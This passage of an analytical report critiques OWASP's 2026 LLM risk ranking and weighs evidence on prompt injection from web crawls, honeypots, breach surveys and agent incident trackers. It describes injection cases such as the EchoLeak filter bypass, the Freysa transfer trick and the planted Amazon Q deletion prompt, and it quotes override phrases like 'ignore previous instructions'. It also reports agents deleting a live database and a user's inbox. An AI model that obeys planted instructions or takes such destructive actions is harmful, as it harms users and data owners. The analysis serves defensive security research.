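| Weaponized LLM Abuse (using AI as a weapon, for example to make disinformation) | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) | The definition is broad, and most cases are not flaws in a language model |

Prompt injection's twelfth place is much less certain than the headlines suggest, because the interval for its rank extends up to fourth place. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the OWASP document states that prompt injection would not make the top ten on raw incidents alone. The ranking also covers 20 candidates, ten of which could not appear on the list under their own names.

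The explanations in the last column are all plausible, but none implies that the experts were wrong. Lambros and Wilson proposed them after seeing the mismatches. They attribute a low record count to defences or novelty and a high one to an overly broad category, so it is hard to think of a pattern of records that would have counted against the vote. Each explanation needs to be tested separately before it can be treated as a finding.

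### What a quarter of the weight can do

According to ReversingLabs, the leaders gave the vote 75% of the weight and the records 25% because the list is a consensus product and they thought one noisy year of data should not override practitioners' judgment. The split was not based on evidence about which source predicts attacks better, and no such evidence exists yet.

A weighted average of the ranks shows how much the split between the vote and the records matters. Prompt injection scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and misinformation scores 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25. Misinformation ranks ten places above prompt injection in the records but averages six and a half places below it after blending. It would overtake prompt injection only if the vote's weight fell below about 45 per cent.

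The project's main method is similar but uses scores instead of ranks, which preserves the size of the gaps between risks. Lambros and Wilson put the expert scores and the estimated incident rates on a common scale and blended them in each of the 16,000 samples. When the project had folded a narrower risk into a broader one, the narrower risk's incidents counted toward the broader category. The model could not cross-check three risks, so the vote alone determined their positions. These included Unbounded Consumption, which climbed the most on the 2026 list.

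The blend supports a coarser ranking than the one OWASP published. Prompt Injection and Sensitive Information Disclosure share the top. The main method puts Prompt Injection slightly ahead, while a simpler blend based only on ranks puts Sensitive Information Disclosure ahead, so Lambros and Wilson decline to rank one above the other. Excessive Agency, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning form a middle group. Lambros and Wilson found no defensible order among Misinformation, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling, which OWASP lists in positions seven to ten. The analysis therefore doesn't support fixing Misinformation before Improper Output Handling just because it is listed three places higher.

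Combining the vote with the records only reordered the ten categories already on the list. The experts ranked Persistent Memory Poisoning fourth and MCP Tool Interface Exploitation seventh out of 20, but the working group held both back from the list. Misinformation ranked thirteenth and stayed on. There may be good reasons for this, since the project has a separate list for agents, and Invicti notes that the 2026 entry for Prompt Injection now covers instructions that persist in memory. Still, a tester would be wrong to assume that the list contains the ten risks that worry experts most.

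### Advisories in place of attacks

About 95 per cent of the labelled records are vulnerability advisories, which can exist without any attack. Only the 342 harm reports are meant to describe things that happened to people. OWASP's launch announcement nevertheless presents the evidence as a record of real events, with Wilson describing "testing that community expertise against thousands of real-world incidents".

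Many records have nothing to do with language models either. The keyword search picked up anything that mentioned AI or machine learning, and AIAAIC covers harms from every kind of automated system. Lambros and Wilson report that 2,394 of the 6,639 records, or 36 per cent, were out of scope, including cases of hiring tools that discriminate and face-recognition systems that misidentify people. That leaves 4,245 records that could be relevant to the ranking.

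Lambros and Wilson contradict this when they discuss the classifier's limits. They write that it never predicts "out of scope", so it assigns a category to every record, including the roughly 38 per cent of the answer key that belongs in none. Both statements cannot be true of the same classifier, so perhaps they refer to two versions, one with the "out of scope" option and one without. If the ranking came from the version without it, and if the answer key is typical of the whole collection, then about 2,500 irrelevant records are inflating the category counts. The correction for precision should remove much of this inflation, except in the harm reports, where nobody has measured precision.

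Weaponized LLM Abuse received 863 records, and the study attributes this large number to a definition that includes deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. The harm database covers those subjects, but it contributed only 342 records in total, so at least 521 of the 863 are vulnerability advisories. An advisory describes a flaw in software, so it is odd to find that many in a category for people using AI as a weapon. The models may have misfiled many of them.

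A related difficulty affects Misinformation. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that a political deepfake video fits three candidate risks because its content is false, somebody made it as a weapon, and it uses video to get past a filter designed for text. The classifier must assign the video to one risk, even though the record could equally count toward either of the others. No adjustment can correct this, since human reviewers also found these cases hard to separate.

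The study includes one small check against 46 AI agent incidents that OWASP's agentic security group had separately selected by hand. When Lambros and Wilson classified these against the same 20 risks, they reproduced 26 per cent of the existing labels, or about 12 of the 46. They offer this as modest corroboration. It beats random guessing, which would match about one label in 20 if all categories were equally common. With only 46 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 40 per cent, but even 40 per cent would be poor. Since the newer categories are supposed to capture agent incidents, this result is a reason to distrust the study's labels.

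### What the robustness test tested

Lambros and Wilson tested whether four other classifiers would change the ranking derived from the records. They conclude that the expert ranking is "robust" because the classifiers did not change it, but that ranking came from a survey of people, so no classifier could have changed it.

Four language models relabelled the records in the answer key to challenge the existing classifier. Under rules set before the test, a challenger would win if it passed a significance test and had a higher balanced accuracy, a measure that gives rare and common categories equal weight. The existing classifier scored 0.863, and the challengers scored 0.744 (Llama 405B), 0.733 (Qwen3 235B), 0.711 (DeepSeek V3) and 0.691 (Mistral Large).

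Three of these four models share names with the models that labelled the records, so the test largely compared a group of models with its own members. All four date from 2024 or 2025 and were no longer "frontier" models by August 2026. A test with the strongest models of that month would have been more demanding.

The answer key may also have favoured the committee. The reviewer's first, blind labels disagreed with the models' consensus 75 per cent of the time, which would be about 900 of the 1,200 records. The final decisions overruled the consensus on 553. If those figures cover the same records, the reviewer switched to the consensus label on at least 347 of them after seeing the models' votes. Some of these changes probably corrected the reviewer's mistakes, but together they make the answer key less neutral for comparing the committee with others.

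Lambros and Wilson name the single reviewer as the study's central limitation and add that the same person was also its statistical reviewer. With only one reviewer, it is impossible to know how often a second expert would have chosen differently, but a disagreement rate of 75 per cent on the first reading suggests that this would happen often.

A further test compared the order of the categories under the existing classifier with their order in the answer key. Spearman's rho, a standard measure of rank agreement, was 0.918. Switching to another model made almost no difference. Llama 405B, for example, changed the figure by 0.001 (95 per cent interval −0.047 to 0.055). This is decent evidence that the order does not depend much on which of these models is used.

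The test cannot show that the order matches the actual threats, because the classifiers and the reviewer all judged records from the same keyword search. If vulnerability databases contain few prompt injections because they were built to hold something else, even a perfect classifier would find few, however common the attacks are in practice.

### The defence effect

The OWASP document explains prompt injection's low rank by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", a line quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Poor detection or silence by victims could produce the same low count, so this explanation needs evidence specifically about defences.

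The study has no data on how many injections attackers attempted or how many succeeded, and it does not compare defended systems with undefended ones. The explanation that defences are stopping injections also does not fit well with the kind of record the study used. Lambros and Wilson write that the data captures the successes that got through, but an advisory requires only that someone find and report a flaw. A filter that stops 98 per cent of malicious prompts would sharply reduce the number of victims while leaving the flaw open for a researcher to report. Defences would reduce the number of advisories only if they removed flaws altogether or made them much harder to find.

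Companies also spend heavily on preventing data leaks, and have done so for far longer than they have worried about prompt injection. Yet sensitive information disclosure ranks near the top by number of records. Anyone who attributes a low count for injection to defensive effort has to explain why similar effort did not lower the count for leaks.

Part of the answer may be that the classifier can give each record only one label. A planted instruction that makes an assistant leak files is both a prompt injection and a disclosure. If the classifier tends to label such records by outcome rather than method, it will count these injections as disclosures. Lambros and Wilson do report that it puts too many records under Sensitive Information Disclosure. Someone could test this explanation by rereading a few hundred disclosure records and counting how many began with an injection.

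Lambros has since given a different explanation in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), where he calls the low kappa "partly a measurement artifact". A CVE entry normally describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. In a prompt injection, the model works as built but acts on text it should not have trusted, so there may be no version to name or patch to issue, and the vendor may deny that anything is broken. This explanation does not depend on defences working, and it fits a collection made up mostly of advisories much better than the defence effect does.

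He also points out that a model acting on a planted instruction produces a fluent, confident answer, without the errors or crashes that monitoring software detects. If so, many successful injections go unnoticed, which would be a much more worrying reason for the low count. All three explanations could be true.

Other remarks from within the project make strong defences seem less likely. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP researcher, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a London trade conference (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). These statements would be consistent with the defence effect if attackers often fool the model but do little damage because its permissions are narrow. That would be a defence of the surrounding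 system, which is what OWASP recommends. This hypothesis is reasonable, and researchers could test it with logs from deployed systems.

None of the rival explanations suggests that prompt injection is unimportant. If the databases are poorly suited to counting it, or if victims fail to notice it, its twelfth place is weak evidence against the experts who ranked it first. It isn't evidence for them either, so the case for first place still rests on their judgment and on the architectural argument that a model can't reliably separate instructions from data.

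### How others have read the study

Most of the published responses come from security companies, and several state the findings more firmly than the study does. Invicti tells readers that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working". Advait Patel, who created a container-security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data shows what has caused real harm. Only 5 per cent of the labelled records are harm reports, so his description of the data does not fit most of them.

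Readers have overstated the misinformation result more than any other. Lambros and Wilson put the probability that the experts and the records disagree about this category at 99 per cent, and warn that the figure does not measure how underrated the risk is. The OWASP document is less careful, arguing in a passage quoted by Invicti that a model's wrong answer can now lead other software to take a wrong action, and that "the record says that failure lands more often than the vote assumes". But the study describes the misinformation records as largely deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation, which are very little help in predicting whether a company's coding assistant will act on an error. The vendor Mend.io goes further and writes that the most expensive failures are those with no attacker, although the study has no data on cost.

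Readers also disagree about where the two rankings match. Bargury, the agent-security entrepreneur who endorsed the list at its launch, said in OWASP's announcement that the clearest agreement was on Excessive Agency. The study gives Sensitive Information Disclosure as its example of a risk near the top of both rankings. This matters because Lambros, in the RockCyber post, advises companies to spend first where the vote and the records agree, reasoning that two independent sources support the same conclusion. The sources are not fully independent, since security practitioners read the same advisories and news stories that fill the databases. Lambros also advises companies to give more weight to data on their own exposure than to any published ranking, which is sounder advice.

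No independent reanalysis of the study appears to have been published, but Lambros and Wilson have made one possible by releasing the code, the labels, the text of 6,142 records, and the whole answer key, which stores the reviewer's blind label, the models' consensus and the final decision separately. A second expert could relabel the 1,200 records to measure how much the two reviewers agree. A statistician could rerun the ranking without the 342 harm reports, or with a different assumption about their recall, to see whether misinformation stays in second place. Finding out which advisories describe flaws that criminals have used would be harder, because the records have internal numbers instead of their original CVE identifiers, and a researcher would have to match them to the source databases by their text.

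## Attack traffic and threat reports from deployed systems

Incident databases leave out nearly all failed attacks. To count attempts, researchers can search the web for instructions planted for AI systems to read, or put decoy servers online and log what strangers send. Neither method covers the mailboxes, shared documents and customer-service chatbots where many AI assistants work, so the results describe attacks in public places much better than attacks on private systems.

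Threat reports often mix attacks on AI systems, such as hiding text in a web page to hijack a shopping assistant, with attacks that use AI as a tool, such as getting a chatbot to write a phishing email. The OWASP lists mainly address attacks on AI systems, so a rise in AI-written phishing is not evidence for or against them.

### Planted instructions on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions. These were about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly by hand. Fewer than half, 12,075, were instructions to AI systems. The others were in harmless text such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

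The 12,075 instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An assistant that opened 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one about every four months. Real assistants don't browse at random, and an attacker may be able to lure one to a particular page, so an assistant's actual exposure could be much higher or lower.

Only 285 of the 24.8 million sites searched carried such instructions. Operators had written 81 per cent of the instructions for their own sites, and more than half of those were in HTTP headers, technical information that a web server sends with a page but browsers do not display.

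Khodayari and colleagues added instructions found through two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387, to study what the instructions were for. One instruction can have several purposes, so the counts for each purpose overlap.

| Purpose | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Do not train on this text |
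| Exposing bots | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word in your reply |
| Overriding the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Ignore your instructions and do something else |
| Manipulating reputations | 1,521 | Give this business only positive reviews |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal your hidden instructions |

The main targets were crawlers and scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Much of the disruption probably comes from site owners who want to keep those programs off their sites. OWASP's broad definition of prompt injection covers all of this disruption. Counting the site owners' notices as attacks raises the coverage of OWASP's list, but few security teams would worry about a copyright notice.

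Google also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, then had its Gemini model classify the matches and people review the results. Most were pranks, business promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, or guidance on how to summarise the page. A small number aimed to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were crude, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers.

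Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a higher share of destructive attacks in its own detection data than Khodayari and colleagues found. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), followed by data destruction (14.2 per cent) and getting past an AI content moderator (9.5 per cent). Unit 42 does not say how many cases these percentages describe. Of the 15,387 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected, only 157, about 1 per cent, were commands such as deleting a database. A security company's detections probably contain more malicious sites than a general web archive does, so neither set of percentages should be treated as representative of the web as a whole.

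Unit 42 also grades severity by the intent behind an instruction, so a one-line comment telling an AI to delete its database is "critical" even if no system obeyed it. The most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for military-style glasses, whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Some used invisible characters, text split across the page, or commands in several languages. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a working ad-review system.

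Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more cases on live sites, including attempts to commit financial fraud and steal access keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that identical wording on several sites suggested organised tools. People copying a well-known phrase from each other would also produce identical wording. In the larger study, 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of all instructions, and four of the ten most common each appeared on only one site.

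These searches are likely to miss the most capable attackers. Someone who knows that defenders search for "ignore previous instructions" can use different wording, and a malicious site can show its instruction only to AI agents. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and most social media. The counts are therefore minimums, and probably far below the true number for skilled attacks.

### What strangers send to decoy servers

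A honeypot is a decoy with no legitimate users, so any traffic it receives is suspect. Several teams have built honeypots that imitate Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama does not require a password by default, and many people leave it open to the internet, perhaps without realising it.

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy servers for 84 days from June to September 2026, two in a commercial data centre and two on a university network. They logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79 per cent of the interactions were only queries about the server's models or software version. Another 19 per cent contained input for the model to process, and 1.4 per cent were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models.

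More than half of the prompts were simple arithmetic, which a stranger can use to check that a model is answering. Senders asked about the model or the system it ran on in 4,148 prompts. Some of these were attempts to extract hidden instructions or passwords, but many were innocent questions such as "What model are you exactly?" Even if all 4,148 counted as prompt injection, they would make up 1.4 per cent of the traffic. Only 19 prompts were requests for harmful content, such as a recipe for an illegal drug.

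The more serious attempts mostly exploited familiar weaknesses in server software. Attackers tried to read password files and cloud access keys, to make the server contact other machines on its internal network, and to install a program that mines cryptocurrency. Some targeted the models themselves, creating a model under the name of a well-known one in 29 cases and inserting text asking for a Bitcoin donation in 27 requests.

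Elzer and colleagues report attempts to exploit nine of the ten OWASP categories, but most of the traffic was scanning, which fits none of them. It is also unclear how they counted nine. The decoys could not detect attacks on training data, yet Data and Model Poisoning must be among the nine, because the only category they name as missing is Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. They may have counted the fake models as poisoning. ATLAS suits the traffic better because it has a tactic for reconnaissance, and the researchers matched what they saw to 14 of its 16 tactics.

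A few sources can dominate a count of attacks. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions against an earlier set of decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days. The most common message from those addresses was "hi". GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, believes a professional group was looking for badly configured servers that would give it free access to commercial models. A separate campaign in the same data, which tried to make servers contact outside machines, probably came from security researchers or bug hunters, so a count of attacks can include people who meant no harm.

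*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes how attackers went from scanning to profit. Pillar Security, the AI-security company where Cohen and Fogel work, recorded 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. They linked some of this activity to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60 per cent, while the owners of the hijacked servers and accounts paid the bills. One of the two addresses that GreyNoise flagged is in the block that Cohen and Fogel attribute to the marketplace, so the two companies probably recorded parts of the same operation, and adding their totals would count it twice.

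Cohen and Fogel say the campaign exploited three categories of the 2025 LLM list, Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency and System Prompt Leakage. They leave out Unbounded Consumption, even though the business depended on using other people's computing power. The thieves got in because authentication was missing, and no category on the list is called missing authentication.

Akamai, an internet-infrastructure company, ran a decoy model server and found that an attacker had used it to install a backdoor that could also deliver a cryptocurrency miner. Apart from starting at an AI program, this was an ordinary server break-in. Decoys tend to attract opportunists like this one. An attacker targeting a particular bank has no reason to visit an anonymous server, so decoy traffic reveals little about the attacks a bank's own assistant faces.

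### How much harm came through flaws in AI

Breach surveys start with organisations that have already suffered harm. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises a study of 602 breached organisations. About one in five reported an attack on its AI models or applications, and 92 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Frequent causes included compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications and wrongly configured cloud services. IBM concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than flaws in a particular model.

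The 92 per cent figure needs a comparison, because only 40 per cent of all the organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data. If the two figures measure the same thing, about 52 per cent of the organisations without an AI breach lacked these controls. The gap between 92 and 52 per cent is large enough to take seriously, although organisations that neglect access controls probably neglect other things too.

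Breaches that involved attacks on the models themselves cost more than the $4.99 million average for all breaches. Those involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, and those involving model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million. These averages aren't enough to calculate what share of the total damage came through AI-specific flaws, because they don't include how many breaches each method caused. Prompt injection and weak access control can also contribute to the same breach.

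Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report is much larger. Its 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches and 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Attackers began 31 per cent of the breaches by exploiting software flaws, which overtook stolen credentials as a starting point for the first time, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The 31 per cent covers flaws in software of every kind, whether or not AI was involved, although the headline of Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) describes these breaches as AI-related.

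Verizon's clearest evidence of AI-related harm concerns "shadow AI", the use of AI services without an employer's approval, which involves no attacker. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the finding that shadow AI had become the third most common non-malicious insider action that Verizon detected, with a share four times that of the previous year. Employees most often submitted company source code. Verizon's press release says that employee use of unapproved AI has tripled to 45 per cent, but the passage quoted in the article gives 45 per cent as the share of employees who regularly use AI, "authorized or not". The share who use unapproved AI is therefore probably smaller than the press release implies.

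*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) notes that research on AI security is extensive but documented incidents in working systems are relatively few, and that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks tuned against a particular model. The contributors include John Sotiropoulos, who helped lead OWASP's agentic list, so the view is partly an insider's. However, the claim about attackers' preferences rests on studies from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer companies used agents. It also concerns only sophisticated attacks, so it doesn't cover simple ones such as planting a sentence in a web page.

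On this evidence, missing access controls and exposed servers account for much of the known harm to AI systems, probably more than prompt injection does. None of the surveys breaks down losses by cause well enough to confirm this. A company with an exposed model server should secure it before commissioning a test of how the model responds to adversarial prompts.

### Attacks that use AI as a tool

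AI companies can detect some of the criminals among their customers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, classified a year of Anthropic's investigations into malicious use of its models and shared some results with Verizon. The sample was 793 actors whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026, according to jcmunera's (2026) blog post *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

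Guru and colleagues sensibly sorted the activity with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary networks, rather than ATLAS, since the victims need not have used AI at all. TechTarget reports that attackers used AI for 15 ATT&CK techniques, and some used it for as many as 40 or 50. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a system, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of observations involved uncommon techniques, which suggests that criminals mostly used AI to speed up familiar ones.

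Anthropic can count only the people it catches on its own service. Its count omits criminals who use another company's model or run their own, and it may also omit the most careful ones who use Claude. The period covered also matters, since Verizon warns that its 2025 data predate the latest advances in frontier models, which may have made uncommon techniques easier.

IBM's survey counts AI-driven attacks separately from attacks on AI. AI-driven attacks rose by 56 per cent in a year and added an average of $1 million to the cost of a breach. A company whose chatbot passes a perfect test could still lose money to an AI-written phishing email. The OWASP list has no category for AI-driven attacks.

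### Where the observed activity fits on the OWASP list

The table compares the main types of activity with the categories of the 2026 LLM list. Several placements are debatable because the categories overlap.

| Observed activity | Nearest category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in web pages | Prompt Injection | Good, although many are site owners' defences against bots |
| Planted text that promotes a business or demands praise | Prompt Injection or Misinformation | Good |
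| Prompts that try to extract hidden instructions | Hidden Context Exposure | Good |
| Fake or altered models under familiar names | Supply Chain or Data and Model Poisoning | Good |
| Attempts to make a model read files or contact other machines | Excessive Agency | Partial: the category describes the permissions and not the attempt |
| Use or resale of someone else's model | Unbounded Consumption | Partial: the category covers the bill but not the missing password |
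| Employees pasting source code into outside AI services | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Partial: there is no attacker and perhaps no flaw in the application |
| Reading server files or installing a cryptocurrency miner through software flaws | None | Poor: these are ordinary server attacks |
| Wrongly configured cloud services around an AI system | None | Poor |
| Scanning for open model servers | None | None: it precedes an attack |
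| AI-written phishing and malware | None | None: AI is the tool and not the target |

The OWASP list covers attacks through a model's input or output well, but it covers the underlying server poorly, and most of the decoy traffic was aimed at the server. OWASP can fairly reply that its other lists cover access control and configuration, and that repeating them would waste places in a list of ten. Splitting the risks between lists works only if the customer orders both kinds of test. A red team that reports on the ten LLM categories alone could give a clean result to a model server that anyone on the internet can use.

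### Is prompt injection common and mostly stopped?

If the defence effect is real, defences should block many attempts, and attacks should succeed much more often on undefended systems. Khodayari and colleagues provide a partial test of both predictions. They took 100 of the planted instructions they had found and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, from plain text to the web server's full response, for a total of 5,200 trials.

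The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6 per cent. On plain text, small models followed it 8 per cent of the time and the other groups between 2.4 and 3.4 per cent. This difference fits the idea that better defences matter, since developers train many newer models to resist such instructions. But even the small models' rate was low, without any of the extra filters that a company might add to a product. The instructions probably failed largely because they were crudely worded.

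Some attacks failed for reasons other than the model's resistance. When the models received the full server response, 25.8 per cent of trials ended in an error because the text was too long for some models. In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The test involved only summaries. An agent that can send email or spend money might respond differently, and a single successful attack could do far more damage.

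The small number of attempts is a bigger problem for the defence effect. Planted instructions are rare on the public web, and serious ones are much rarer. If one small model had read each of the 13 data-theft instructions once as plain text, an 8 per cent success rate would have produced about one success. Incident databases would therefore contain few such cases even if nobody had defended against them. The evidence from the public web fits uncommon, crude attacks better than common attacks that are mostly stopped.

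Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives through material the model reads, on the decoy servers. This is unsurprising, because anyone who reaches an open server can already give the model instructions and has little need to hide them in a document. The decoy servers therefore cannot settle whether indirect prompt injection occurs in other deployed systems.

Logs from email assistants, coding agents and customer-service bots would be better evidence. If they showed frequent attempts that filters mostly stopped, OWASP's explanation would be right for the systems that matter most to its readers. Until someone publishes such figures, that explanation remains a reasonable guess, though the public-web data suggest otherwise.

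## Case reports: agent incidents and the agentic list

Case reports can cover incidents in private mailboxes, code repositories and company databases, which decoy servers and web archives miss. They often include enough detail to work out what went wrong and whether a test would have caught it. But because people choose which cases to write up, the reports are much better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail.

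### How OWASP drew up the agentic list

OWASP's agentic group started with a taxonomy of agent threats, released early in 2025. It then published a threat-modelling guide and advice for developers, and condensed this work into ten entries in December. OWASP (2025) credits the list to more than a year of work by over 100 researchers, practitioners and technology companies. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention "hundreds of experts" and thousands of comments. Neither announcement includes a scoring formula or a rule for how much evidence an entry needed.

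Many of the endorsements OWASP published at launch came from companies that sell protection for agents. Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who sat on the review board, called the list a "thoroughly validated foundation". Tal Skverer of Astrix Security was more careful, praising the list's speed but noting that agents in production were still at an early stage.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say of the ten entries on the agentic list, "These are not theoretical risks." They name an example for six of them, but none for identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or exploitation of human trust.

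Four of the six examples are flaws that researchers demonstrated: EchoLeak, an exploit of a GitHub connector, code execution in the AutoGPT agent, and an attack on Gemini's memory. The fifth, the tampered Amazon Q coding extension, involved a real attacker but no reported damage. In the sixth, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database without any attack. The announcement therefore includes no case in which an attacker harmed someone through an agent. The risks may still be real, but the phrase "not theoretical" covers evidence of very different strength.

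### What the incident tracker holds

The agentic group also keeps a public table of exploits and incidents, which gives each case a short summary, category labels and links to further analysis. An autumn 2025 version had 17 entries. Five describe a real attack or real damage: the Amazon Q and Replit cases, a Google coding tool that wiped a user's directory, attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint document server, and a malicious add-on that secretly copied users' emails to its maker. The other twelve are mainly flaws that researchers found or demonstrated.

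The summaries can make it hard to tell a real attack from a demonstration. In one demonstration, staged by the security company Trustwave, a malicious agent advertised itself in a directory with false claims, won a task from a judging agent, and leaked the data it received. The summary reads like a report of a real crime.

The tracker's rules also affect what it can show. *ASI Tracker*, by the outside contributor ppcvote (2026), quotes three of them. Contributors must refer to other companies' work without repeating it, distinguish agents from simple chatbots, and analyse incidents "with agentic threats in mind", going beyond labels such as data leak and prompt injection. The last two rules make sense for a teaching resource, but they also lead contributors to look for agentic threats in every case they submit, so it's unsurprising that the entries fit a list of such threats.

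In May 2026, ppcvote proposed three additions because the tracker had no cases of agents that handle cryptocurrency. In one, an attacker broke into the control panel of a trading agent called AIXBT and queued two instructions that transferred out about $106,000. Another was a laboratory demonstration of memory poisoning. In the third, players in a public game paid for each attempt to persuade an agent called Freysa to break its one rule, which was never to approve an outgoing transfer. After 481 failed attempts, one player convinced it that its transfer tool was for incoming money and won about $47,000.

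Freysa is an unusual incident because its makers invited the attacks, but it is useful for judging tests. If every attempt had the same 1-in-482 chance of success, a suite of 50 attempts would have found the weakness about 10 per cent of the time. A fixed suite would probably have done worse, because the winning message was cleverer than a typical earlier one.

### What the quarterly round-ups add

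OWASP has published round-ups of recent exploits since early 2025. OWASP (2025) says its round-up for the second quarter of 2025 draws on online sources and direct reports, and includes documented exploits and research that uncovered vulnerabilities. The 2026 editions also include both. OWASP says its first-quarter report isn't exhaustive, and describes the second-quarter edition as six selected cases and the third-quarter edition as selected major incidents and disclosures.

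The first-quarter report covers eight cases from 1 January to 11 April 2026 and maps them to the LLM list and the agentic list. The table is based on SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* and the summary by the news site Claw Times. The last column shows the kind of evidence each case provides.

| Case | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican government breach | Attackers used Claude and other AI tools to break into agencies and expose about 150 GB of tax and voter data | Real harm, with AI as the attacker's tool |
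| OpenClaw | An agent deleted the contents of a user's inbox | Real harm, no attacker |
| Meta's internal agent | The agent exposed data through a privilege or configuration failure | Data exposure, no attacker reported |
| Vertex AI "Double Agent" | An agent with too many default permissions could reach data and credentials in Google's cloud | Demonstrated flaw |
| Claude Code source leak | The coding tool's source code leaked, and a malware campaign used it as a lure | Real attack, with the leak as bait |
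| Mercor and LiteLLM | Compromised versions of a software tool led to a breach at an AI data supplier | Real attack through the supply chain |
| Flowise | Attackers exploited a flaw that let them run code in a tool for building agents | Real attack through a software flaw |
| GrafanaGhost | Planted instructions could make an AI feature leak data | Demonstrated flaw |

Four of the eight cases involved attackers, but none of those attackers is reported to have succeeded by feeding malicious text to a victim's model. The only case named as prompt injection, GrafanaGhost, is an attack path that someone found, with no reported attacker. Claw Times nevertheless says one of the report's main patterns is that prompt injection has become practical for leaking company data. A working demonstration supports the word "practical" but doesn't show that attackers are using the method.

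Some of the distinctions disappear when others retell the cases. Claw Times says that Vertex AI "was exploited", while SC Media attributes the finding to researchers and describes what an agent could do. Claw Times also calls the round-up a "compliance reference" for security teams, but eight selected stories are a weak basis for one.

The Mexican case fits the categories least well. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026), a single operator compromised nine government agencies between late December and mid-February. OWASP files the case under Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure, and Tool Misuse. Sensitive Information Disclosure describes the outcome well enough, but the other two labels seem to refer to the attacker's AI, which was doing roughly what the attacker wanted. The agencies would have learned nothing about this break-in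 by testing their own chatbots.

### Would a test have found it?

EchoLeak is the strongest evidence for the list, because the attack fits the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, almost exactly. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's emails and files. In 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that a stranger could attack a user by sending an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant retrieved the email, followed the instructions, and put confidential data in the web address of an image. The user's browser then requested the image, which sent the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that no customers were affected.

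A tester using the list would have known to plant instructions in an email, but Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions and another for links to outside sites. Aim's email got past the first by seeming to address the human reader, and past the second with an unusual link format. Microsoft's system could easily have passed a suite of standard injection tests under the correct heading. Finding EchoLeak required studying each defence and combining several weaknesses.

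The Amazon Q attack began outside the model, when an attacker used a poorly restricted access token in July 2025 to get a malicious change into the code of Amazon's extension for programmers. The change contained a prompt telling the coding agent to delete files and cloud resources, and Amazon released it in an official update. Cycode says the instructions reached nearly a million developers, but that may be the size of the extension's user base rather than the number who installed the compromised version. Amazon said a syntax error kept the instructions from running.

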